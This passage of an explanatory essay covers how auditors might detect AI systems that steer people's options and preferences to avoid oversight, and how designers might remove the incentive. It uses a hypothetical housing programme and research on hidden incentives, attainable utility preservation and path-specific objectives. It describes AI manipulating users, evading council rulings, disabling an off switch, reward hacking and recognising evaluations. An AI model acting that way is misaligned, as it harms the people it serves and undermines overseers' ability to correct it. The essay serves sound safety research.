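The programme must also have kept the same standard for referring cases. If a manager told it to refer less often, or if it has begun to file friends as single people without asking, the change will look like learning in the replay. The auditor can check by looking for the ruling or fact that settled each of the 40 cases that today's version no longer refers.

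The programme must not affect the similar town. Suppose friends who cannot find a house in the programme's town move to the similar town and apply there. If they account for 10 of the 130 referrals, the comparison figure should be about 120, and the programme's share falls from 90 to about 80.

The result also depends on the order of the steps. The auditor could instead run the first-year version on this town's present cases. If it would refer 55 of them, today's version refers 15 fewer, so learning seems to explain 15 cases instead of 40. The figure is smaller because hardly any groups apply in this town now, so knowing how to handle shared households makes little difference. An auditor should report both figures, since 40 correctly measures the effect of learning on the old cases and 15 correctly measures it on the new ones.

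Even if every assumption holds, the 90 cases show only that the programme had an effect. The programme might have built small flats because they were cheap, published a forecast that put groups off, or built flats with connecting doors. The auditor can't ask the people concerned, because 90 is a difference between totals and there is no list of names behind it. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about performative power, their measure of a firm's influence over people. They treat a high value as a reason to investigate and say that showing harm takes further argument.

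### Drawing the programme's incentives

An auditor can look for a motive by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, which Everitt and colleagues use in their test for control incentives. Its arrows run from each fact to the facts it directly affects, and an arrow into the decision means the decision-maker knows that fact when it chooses.

For the housing programme, the decision is what to build and what advice to give applicants. The main paths are:

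- decision → homes on offer → group applications → cases awaiting a ruling → waiting time → score
- decision → applicants' wishes → group applications, and from there to the score as before
- decision → construction cost → score
- decision → residents' loss of shared homes
- council's existing view → rulings → score

By that test, the programme can have an instrumental control incentive over anything on a path from the decision to the score, including group applications and applicants' wishes. The path from the decision to the residents' loss doesn't continue to the score, so the programme has no incentive to cause or prevent that loss. It also has no incentive to control the council's existing view, because no arrow leads from the decision to that view.

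The exact definition of this incentive uses an imagined mixture of two decisions. Let U be the score and X the number of group applications. Let X_d be the number there would be if the programme made some other decision, d, and let U with the subscript X_d be the score if the programme kept its actual decision but received X_d applications. An incentive over X exists if, for some d and under every optimal policy,

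E[U_{X_d} | what the programme knows] ≠ E[U | what the programme knows].

Invented costs show how this works. The programme chooses the building with the lower total cost.

| | Flats only | Mixed building |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 50 | 45 |
| Rulings on group applications | 2 | 20 |
| Total cost | 52 | 65 |

The programme builds the flats. If it had built them but received the applications that a mixed building would have attracted, its total cost would have been 50 + 20 = 70 instead of 52. Its influence on group applications therefore affects its score, so the incentive exists.

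This still doesn't show that the programme chose the flats because of that incentive. To find out, the auditor can remove the cost of rulings from the score and run the programme again. It would then pick the mixed building, at 45 against 50, so it must have chosen the flats at least partly to keep groups from applying. If the flats had cost only 40 to build, the incentive would still exist, because 60 differs from 42. But the programme would choose the flats with or without the cost of rulings, so the lost applications would be a side effect.

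An auditor can run this check easily on a planner with an explicit score. If training has turned the preference into a habit, changing the score has no effect until somebody retrains the system, which may be expensive. The diagram also has to be accurate. Everitt and colleagues note that many of the arrows follow directly from the designers' choices, which helps, but that it is hard to represent causes that change over time in such diagrams. If the programme starts advising applicants only in its third year, a diagram from its first year will lack the path through the applicants' wishes.

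### Testing whether training finds the incentive

A system may never act on an incentive that appears in its diagram. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes three stages. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way. In a complicated setting, an auditor who sees nothing suspicious can't tell whether the incentive is hidden or the system is not good enough to exploit it.

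The researchers therefore built *unit tests*, a programming term for small checks of a single component. The tasks are so simple that a system will almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training reveals. One is the forecasting task described earlier, in which a learner can do slightly worse now to make its world more predictable later. The other is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

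In this version, a learner plays against its own previous move, so its reward depends on what it did last round and what it does now.

| Last round | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives ½ more reward in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. A learner gets 0 per round if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. The researchers set up the learners to care only about the current round, so they should defect. If a learner mostly cooperates, its training has revealed an incentive to improve its own future circumstances, and it fails the test.

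Whether learners failed depended on the training method, even though the rewards stayed the same.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the current reward | Almost never failed |
| Population-based training | Often failed with large populations and frequent selection |
| An outer process that adjusts learners to raise their total reward over recent rounds | Failed only when it counted more than one round |
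| Q-learning on the current reward | Failed in 10 of 30 runs, from a specially chosen start |

Population-based training, the selection method from the forecasting experiment, here replaced the worst fifth of the learners at regular intervals. It revealed the incentive partly because selection depends on results from several rounds, which favours learners whose earlier actions improved their later results.

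But learners sometimes failed even when selection took place after every round. The researchers suggest that this happened because a learner's actions are correlated from one round to the next. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be in the higher-reward position when selection takes place.

Q-learning can go wrong for a related reason, even without selection. If both rows of the table were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would correctly prefer to defect. But a learner that keeps repeating the same move mostly encounters two of the four entries, −½ for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating, so it can estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting. In the experiments, Q-learning always defected unless the researchers gave it one artificial memory of a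 bad experience with defecting and started it in the higher-reward position.

Besides examining the score, an auditor would need to know how the company trained and selected the system, and to repeat the tests after any change.

The paper also tests a remedy called *context swapping*. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment, and each moves to the next copy after every round. If a learner cooperates in one round, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains nothing by preparing its surroundings. With swapping, failures fell to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and no Q-learning run failed. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

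Swapping learners between environments could also help detect steering. If a behaviour disappears when learners are moved before they can benefit from its effects, those benefits were probably sustaining it. But this works only if each learner is trained only on its own results. If a company trained one housing programme on the combined results of every town, moving copies between towns would change nothing, because the programme would be rewarded whichever town benefited.

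Context swapping did not work in the paper's more realistic experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user makes that type of user more interested in the topic, and user types that like what they see visit more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Context swapping made no significant difference to these shifts. The researchers had expected it to be unsuitable, because the copies of the site become different over time and what works on one may not work on another.

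*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* also reports that population-based training increased the shifts only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that accuracy, it caused less change than ordinary training. An auditor could therefore find nothing in a weak early version of a system, even though a more capable version might exploit the same incentive. As in the other simulations, the researchers designed the environment so that the recommender could influence users.

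*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. A system is *consequence-blind*, in the post's terms, if it does not pursue incentives to influence its surroundings. The results are harder to interpret for a language model than for a learner with no knowledge of the world, because language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma. A model that cooperates may be imitating a reasonable player rather than trying to improve its own future. A tester would have to disguise the game so that the model did not recognize it.

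A language model can also begin to optimize something during use, without further training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when the model's output changes the world and those changes affect what it produces next. Through this loop, the model can pursue an objective, sometimes an unstated one, and cause harmful side effects. A test with a fixed list of questions would miss this, because nothing the model writes affects the next question.

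### Measuring how much power a system has

An auditor can also estimate a firm's performative power, which is the largest change the firm could cause in people through its system. Hardt and colleagues point out that this doesn't require knowing the firm's objective or whether the firm achieves it. Because performative power is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on it.

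Sometimes existing data are enough to detect steering. Hardt and colleagues reuse a 2015 study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from second place to first gained it 0.0048 clicks per appearance. Advertisements in second place received about 0.023 clicks per appearance, so the gain was 21%. The calculation assumes that the advertisements one person sees do not affect what another person clicks on.

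Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, went further and ran their own field experiment on Google and Bing. They did not need the companies' cooperation, because they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results after the search engine had sent them:

1. A participant searched for something in the normal way.
2. The extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random, applied it, and then showed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice.
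3. The arrangement could be the original page, a page with two of the top three results swapped, or a page without advertisements or shopping boxes.
4. The extension recorded the position of the link the participant clicked on, but not the search itself or the site visited.

If a participant repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement, so nobody saw the results change places. The researchers also discarded each person's first four days, when participants were most likely to be thinking about the study. Over five months, 85 people produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

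Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 44%. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. In the small share of searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the combination of a lower position with advertisements and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

In every arrangement, the result placed first got the most clicks on average. Google's top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, so Google's order did reflect relevance to some extent.

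The extension's random choices did not change what people wanted from one search to the next, so the experiment shows that a search engine can redirect a large share of people's choices just by changing the order of its results. It does not show that Google uses this power to make people more predictable, or that their interests change as a result.

The researchers recruited people they knew or contacted rather than a random sample, and only about 600 searches were on Bing. The analysis also assumes that rearranging one page did not affect how people used the next. Larger changes would have threatened that assumption by making the service noticeably worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that an earlier Bing experiment, part of the European Commission's competition case against Google, had to stop after a week for that reason.

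A regulator could use such measurements in cases like the one against Google. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. In a hypothetical example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 80% of a rival site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the page diverts about 53% of the clicks on those results, Google can redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

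A town could run a similar experiment by showing shared houses at the top of its housing brochure to a random half of enquirers and at the bottom to the other half. If 12% of the first half and 5% of the second apply as groups, the order of the brochure alone can change what at least 7% of enquirers do. The programme probably has more influence than this, since it can also advise people and decide what to build.

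Such a result would be most useful for deciding which systems to examine with a replay or a diagram, since systems with little power gain little from steering. It would not show that the programme had steered anyone.

### Where detection breaks down

The replay test needs a similar town that has never used the programme. Once every town uses it, an auditor can still measure what the programme has learned, but cannot separate its effects from outside changes. In the example, the auditor would see only the total of 120, not the separate 30 and 90. The auditor could not then rule out a claim by the programme's operator that changing tastes caused all of it, or a claim by residents that the programme did.

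Governments could avoid this by introducing the programme in randomly chosen towns first. The other towns would provide a comparison until they joined. Randomizing a brochure within one town is a poor substitute, because it measures the brochure's effect on people whom the programme may have been influencing for years. The Facebook experiments had the same weakness.

Slow effects are hard to see even with good records. Fybish and Susnjak note that the effects of a feedback loop may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. Suppose the programme reduces the number of cases that need a ruling by 5% a year. In the first year the number falls from 200 to 190, which is less than the ordinary variation of about 13 cases either way. After ten years it is down to about 120, but an auditor who only compared each year with the one before might never have found anything unusual.

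People can also disagree about the starting point. Officials may already have been turning groups away at the counter before the programme arrived, which would make the first-year total of 200 too low. Residents might then want a comparison with the number of groups that would have applied if treated fairly. No archive contains those cases, and estimating them requires deciding what fair treatment would have been.

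The people who judge the evidence may have changed as well. Suppose in the first year the housing staff thought an application from four friends raised a difficult question. After ten years of small flats, new staff read the same file and conclude that four single people filled in the wrong form. If the programme has learned from the staff, it will classify the file the same way. The replay will then count the case among the 40 that learning explains, even though steering produced the judgement. The auditor could reduce this problem by using decisions recorded at the time, or by asking people from a town without the programme to judge the old files.

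Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones at rates well above chance.

### Which changes leave a trace

Removing options is the easiest kind of steering to detect. If the programme withdraws large homes, they disappear from the list on a particular date. Residents can compare the old brochure with the new one, and some people will remember being refused.

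Making surroundings uniform is harder to detect because it can happen through many small decisions. The programme might recommend a standard floor plan to the architects, a standard lease to the lawyers, and a standard form to the housing office. Each recommendation saves money and seems reasonable by itself. An auditor could count how many different floor plans the town built each year, but would have to work out how much of the decline came from the programme's recommendations rather than from fashion or building costs.

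Steering that changes what people want is the hardest to detect. Nobody can observe a preference directly, and different measures of a population's variety can give conflicting results, as they did for the ChatGPT conversations. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, estimated preferences made the most manipulative recommender look much less harmful than it was. Residents may sincerely deny that anything has changed, so the auditor would need a record of how they wanted to live before the town started using the programme.

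## Designs that weaken the incentive

Auditors may find little evidence of the most harmful steering, so designers have good reason to make steering less rewarding. They can make it easier for the AI to ask for guidance, penalize steering, or stop rewarding the AI for what it gains by steering. So far, support for these remedies comes mostly from arguments and small simulated worlds.

### Making asking cheap

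In the earlier payoff example, the housing programme loses 2 points by asking the council and 1 by withdrawing large homes, so it withdraws the homes. If it lost only 0.5 points by asking, it would score 9.5 by asking and 9 by withdrawing the homes, so it would ask. The town could reduce the loss from asking by letting one official give, within days, a provisional ruling that the council could later overturn.

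The designers could also leave the delay as it is and count less of it in the score. The programme would then sometimes request a ruling that residents would rather do without, but on the earlier figures this leaves them only 0.5 worse off, while harmful steering leaves them 5 worse off. Designers should not go as far as rewarding requests, however, because a programme that earned points for each one would gain by creating disputes.

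If the programme needs many rulings, a general rule that covers many applications would help more than a quick ruling on each. If twenty groups each needed their own ruling, the price of a ruling would have to fall below 0.05 before the programme would ask for rulings instead of withdrawing large homes.

The programme may also predict an answer that lowers its score. Suppose again there is an even chance that the council will require a design worth 3 less. Even with no penalty for asking, asking would be worth only 8.5 on average, while steering would still be worth 9.

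### Asking before anything can change

The council could instead rule on imagined cases before the programme starts, including whether friends count as a household. The programme could then score 10 by building the right design, so it would have no reason to withdraw large homes and score only 9.

Designers can also have an AI ask in advance which features of its surroundings it may change. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the AI chooses the most informative questions to ask a human overseer. The housing programme might ask whether it may reduce the number of large homes, or whether it may advise people about whom to live with. A few such permissions could cover many cases that nobody has imagined individually.

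The main objection is that people may judge imagined cases poorly. Councillors who have never met a group like the four friends may picture students holding parties. They will also miss details that would come up in a real application, which was the reason for leaving gaps in the objective.

Treating early rulings as provisional would help, especially if the council reviews them on a fixed schedule. If the first real application reopens the question, the programme again gains by making sure that no group ever applies. If the council instead reviews the ruling every two years, preventing applications does not stop the review, though it leaves the council with less evidence.

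An early ruling can also leave the programme with an incentive to discourage the cases the ruling covers. If the council has decided that groups must get a design worth 3 less, each group lowers the score, so the programme scores higher by discouraging them. The friends still go without a house, although this is no longer steering by the definition used here, since the question is settled.

### Charging for lost options

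Another remedy is to penalise the AI for removing options. In the payoff example, any penalty above 1 for withdrawing large homes brings the value of steering below 8, so the programme asks instead.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a general charge of this kind, called *attainable utility preservation*. Their agent has a main task and a list of auxiliary goals. For each action, it estimates how well it could pursue every auxiliary goal afterwards, and compares this with how well it could do so after a moment of inaction:

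penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(inaction)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σᵢ Qᵢ(inaction)

Here Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to house families, single people and groups, and the programme could score 10 on each after doing nothing. If permanently withdrawing large homes cut the score for groups to 4, the penalty would be 6, or 0.2 after dividing by 30. Steering scores 1 point more than asking before the penalty, so λ would have to exceed 5 to make the programme ask.

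The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could hide from them without being penalized, because staying on would increase its ability to achieve every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid side effects such as wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. They used randomly chosen auxiliary goals, usually 30, and found that as few as five could be enough. An action like breaking a machine affects many goals at once, so the agent can often protect what people care about without knowing what that is. A version that learned by trial and error failed one test by disabling its off switch, because comparing one action with one moment of inaction understated the delayed effects. In these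 tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.

The housing programme would expose a different weakness, because the penalty protects the agent's own abilities. If the programme could easily build large homes again next year, withdrawing them would barely reduce its ability to house groups, even though the four friends would have left town by then. If that ability fell from 10 to 9.5, λ would have to exceed 60 to deter the withdrawal.

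Some recent work instead measures what people can do. It builds on *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 as the amount of information that someone's actions can carry into the future state of the world. A housing applicant who can choose among four forms that each reliably lead to a different kind of home has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, but she has none if every form leads to the same flat.

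It is hard to decide which differences between options matter. An applicant who can choose among identical flats on four floors also has 2 bits of empowerment, so a programme that maximized empowerment could replace shared houses with a choice of floor. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure based on a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, given what they know about the AI's behaviour. An option that residents have never heard of would therefore add little.

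A measure of what people could get if they wanted it doesn't depend on which goals they currently have, so a programme that talked applicants out of sharing would not raise its score. But somebody still has to decide which possible goals to include and how much each is worth. Lindner and colleagues make the same criticism of penalties on change. They point out that it takes a value judgement to say that an agent may alter the weather slightly by moving about but may not cause a hurricane.

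One person's options can also conflict with another's. If groups can claim large houses, large families wait longer for them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses this by combining the power of a whole population, over time, into a single fair total. What makes the total fair is a value question too, although people can debate it before the system starts.

### Removing credit for protected changes

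A penalty for steering must outweigh what the AI gains by it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead remove that gain from the AI's calculation. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers can rarely write a good reward for such beliefs, but they may be able to stop the AI from gaining by changing them.

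The method works in four steps:

1. The designers draw a causal diagram of the AI's surroundings and mark the delicate part, Z.
2. They choose a default action, or a default policy, that they trust.
3. They estimate how Z would develop under the default.
4. They score each action the AI might take by the reward it would bring if Z developed in that default way, whatever the action really does to Z.

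In Farquhar and colleagues' first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues mark the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as though the person stayed on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it responds to changes in the person's position without trying to cause them.

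The housing programme's choice between two buildings illustrates the effect. Flats had an ordinary cost of 50, plus 2 for rulings on the group applications they would attract, while a mixed building had an ordinary cost of 45, plus 20 for rulings. Suppose the designers mark the number of group applications as delicate.

| How the programme counts rulings | Flats only | Mixed building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
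| As each building would really cause them | 52 | 65 | Flats |
| As if the mixed building were the default | 70 | 65 | Mixed |
| As if flats were the default | 52 | 47 | Mixed |

The choice of default makes no difference here because it adds the same amount to both totals. It can matter when the delicate part affects the two plans' values differently.

This approach avoids one fault of side-effect penalties. The programme gets no credit for keeping applications at their default level, so it has no incentive to prevent changes that residents make themselves. Farquhar and colleagues also show that several earlier proposals work in a similar way. One is the counterfactual learner that cannot gain by forging a message, where the protected part is the AI's own objective.

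But the AI can still change the delicate part by accident. If flats cost 40 to build, the programme compares 60 with 65 and builds flats, and the group applications disappear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

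Their second experiment tested a case without stability, using the simulated news site from the work on hidden incentives and marking the users' interests as delicate. Removing the credit for changing those interests slowed their drift over 2,000 steps, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The interests still drifted because the simulation assumed that users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, looked better at first, but it eventually produced more drift because it made the recommender more accurate.

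Finding a harmful accident disproves stability, but Farquhar and colleagues consider proving it an open problem. They also note that beliefs are hard to observe and that deciding what to mark as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Except for effects one step ahead, no experiment can measure the quantity the method needs, because the AI would have to take one action while part of the world behaved as if it had taken another. Designers have to estimate the quantity in a simulation or make further assumptions, and a town has no reliable simulation of how its residents' wishes would have developed.

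### When the person being helped can change

Preferences cause a problem of their own, because people use them to judge the result. Carroll and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Bob and the conspiracy theories, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to deal with this. Their *dynamic-reward* model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
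- A, the actions available to the AI.
- T, the probabilities with which each action leads to a new state of the world and a new state of mind.
- R_θ, the ratings that the person would give to any event while in state of mind θ.

A person in one state of mind can also rate what happens in another. The ordinary Bob would not want conspiracy content even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and the conspiracy theorist would want it even if he stopped being one. To get an objective, the designers have to choose whose ratings count at each step. One choice is to add up the ratings people give as events happen:

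real-time total = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Recommenders that maximize long-term clicks have roughly this objective. The same objective led the AI to expose Bob, because his later approval outweighed his first objection.

One correction is to keep using Bob's initial ratings, but this risks reward lock-in, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will expose him to conspiracy theories again. Relearning his preferences occasionally may not prevent this, since he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

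An example based on the cooking game *Overcooked* is even closer to steering. A human player and a robot make soup together. At first the player likes only delivering finished dishes, but would start to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximizes the player's initial preferences has an incentive to block the way to the pot so that the player never adds an onion, even when adding one would improve their joint score. Blocking the way prevents the experience that would have raised a new question about what the player wants. Carroll and colleagues derived this incentive theoretically and did not train a robot to show it.

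An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can also lead them into a life they hate. For example, if Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, the AI makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he hates the life and rates every day of it at −10.

### Short planning horizons

An AI that plans only a little way ahead will miss some of these opportunities. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of shortening the horizon:

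- The AI cannot carry out influence that takes longer than the horizon.
- Influence with an early cost, as in Bob's case, may no longer repay it in time.
- The AI may overlook later harm. A recommender that looks one click ahead will choose clickbait, although it makes users distrust the site.

The third effect works against the first two. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, long horizons give an AI an incentive to change people's preferences. Suppose an AI can irreversibly move a person from one set of preferences to another. If the change allows a higher average rating than the AI could achieve otherwise, an AI that maximizes the real-time total will make the change once its horizon is long enough.

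A short horizon would block the housing programme's slow steering more than its fast steering. Suppose advising applicants to live alone loses the programme 3 points in the first year and gains it 2 in each later year. This produces a net gain only in the third year, so a programme with a two-year horizon would not do it. Withdrawing large homes loses 1 point and gains 2 in the same year, so it produces a net gain at any horizon. A two-year horizon would also make the programme worse at choosing buildings that should last sixty years.

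### Eight notions of alignment

No horizon removes every incentive, so the choice of objective still matters. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose ratings count.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob because he will approve later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI can gain from any influence that wins final approval |
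| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It locks Bob in, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help the person to better preferences, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no change to how they would have developed | Often the AI can only do nothing |
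| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | The AI chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often the AI can only do nothing |

The last objective, which the paper proposes, allows influence that every possible version of the person would accept. A policy π qualifies only if

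E[total rating by R_θ under π] ≥ E[total rating by R_θ under inaction], for every θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for some versions of the person without making it worse for others. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. The same is true for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she would resent now but welcome once she felt energetic. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, but many people would want the trainer to nudge her.

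The examples are small and invented. They prove that each objective can fail and don't show how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every possible set of preferences and how each action changes them, so better information about people would not solve the problem.

This is a serious problem for remedies that rely on a particular version of a person. Rulings made in advance resemble initial reward if the AI must follow them forever, and could hold residents to views they would have outgrown. Short horizons are a milder form of myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with natural-shifts reward, so using these objectives to protect residents' wishes may also prevent an AI from helping residents reconsider them. Carroll and colleagues also liken ordinary training on human approval to final reward, because people rate a chatbot's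 answer after it has influenced them, which may encourage flattery.

The result is much less of a problem for remedies that don't depend on how a person's preferences develop. A charge for removing large homes stays the same whether or not residents still want them, as long as the designers don't update it from later surveys. A path-specific objective can protect the number of applications without requiring a judgement about what anyone ought to want. Cheaper rulings also remain useful, though they can't settle whether the council should trust a preference that the programme helped to produce.

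### Combining the remedies

An AI can steer by removing options, making surroundings uniform, or changing what people want. None of these remedies reliably prevents all three, but some compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, the path-specific objective removes the AI's reason to keep groups away, but when flats cost 40 to build, an AI with this objective still chooses them by a margin of 5. Adding a penalty of more than 5 for the side effect, the loss of large homes, reverses the choice.

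Cheap rulings are still necessary, because neither of these stops the programme from quietly filing the four friends as single people when they apply. A reasonable combination for the town would therefore be:

- a quick provisional ruling for each new kind of case, with regular reviews by the council
- a charge for homes and kinds of lease that the programme removes
- no credit for changes in who applies or in what applicants want.

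The last item also addresses much of the pressure towards uniformity. A standard lease might reduce the programme's printing costs and discourage unusual households from applying. If the mix of applicants were protected, only the saving on printing would count in favour of the lease.

The designers would have to apply the penalty and the protection to different things. If they marked the large homes themselves as delicate, the programme would calculate its score as though the homes were still there, so the penalty for removing them would never apply. They would also need to write the penalty so that it didn't give the programme a reason to obstruct a council that chose to sell some large homes. Even together, the penalty and the protection would do little to stop the programme's ordinary advice from changing people's wishes by accident.

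Researchers have tried parts of this on language-model agents. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) draws on the idea of empowerment. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation by penalizing actions that a group of overseers scores differently from a cautious default. They report fewer violations in software tasks and text-based games, but they did not test whether an agent kept value questions from arising.

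No known experiment has tested the full combination on a current language-model agent. Asking and charging would be easier to add, since a developer can build both into the software around the model. Removing credit is harder because the developer would have to estimate what users would have wanted if they had never talked to the model, then train on that estimate instead of their actual approval.
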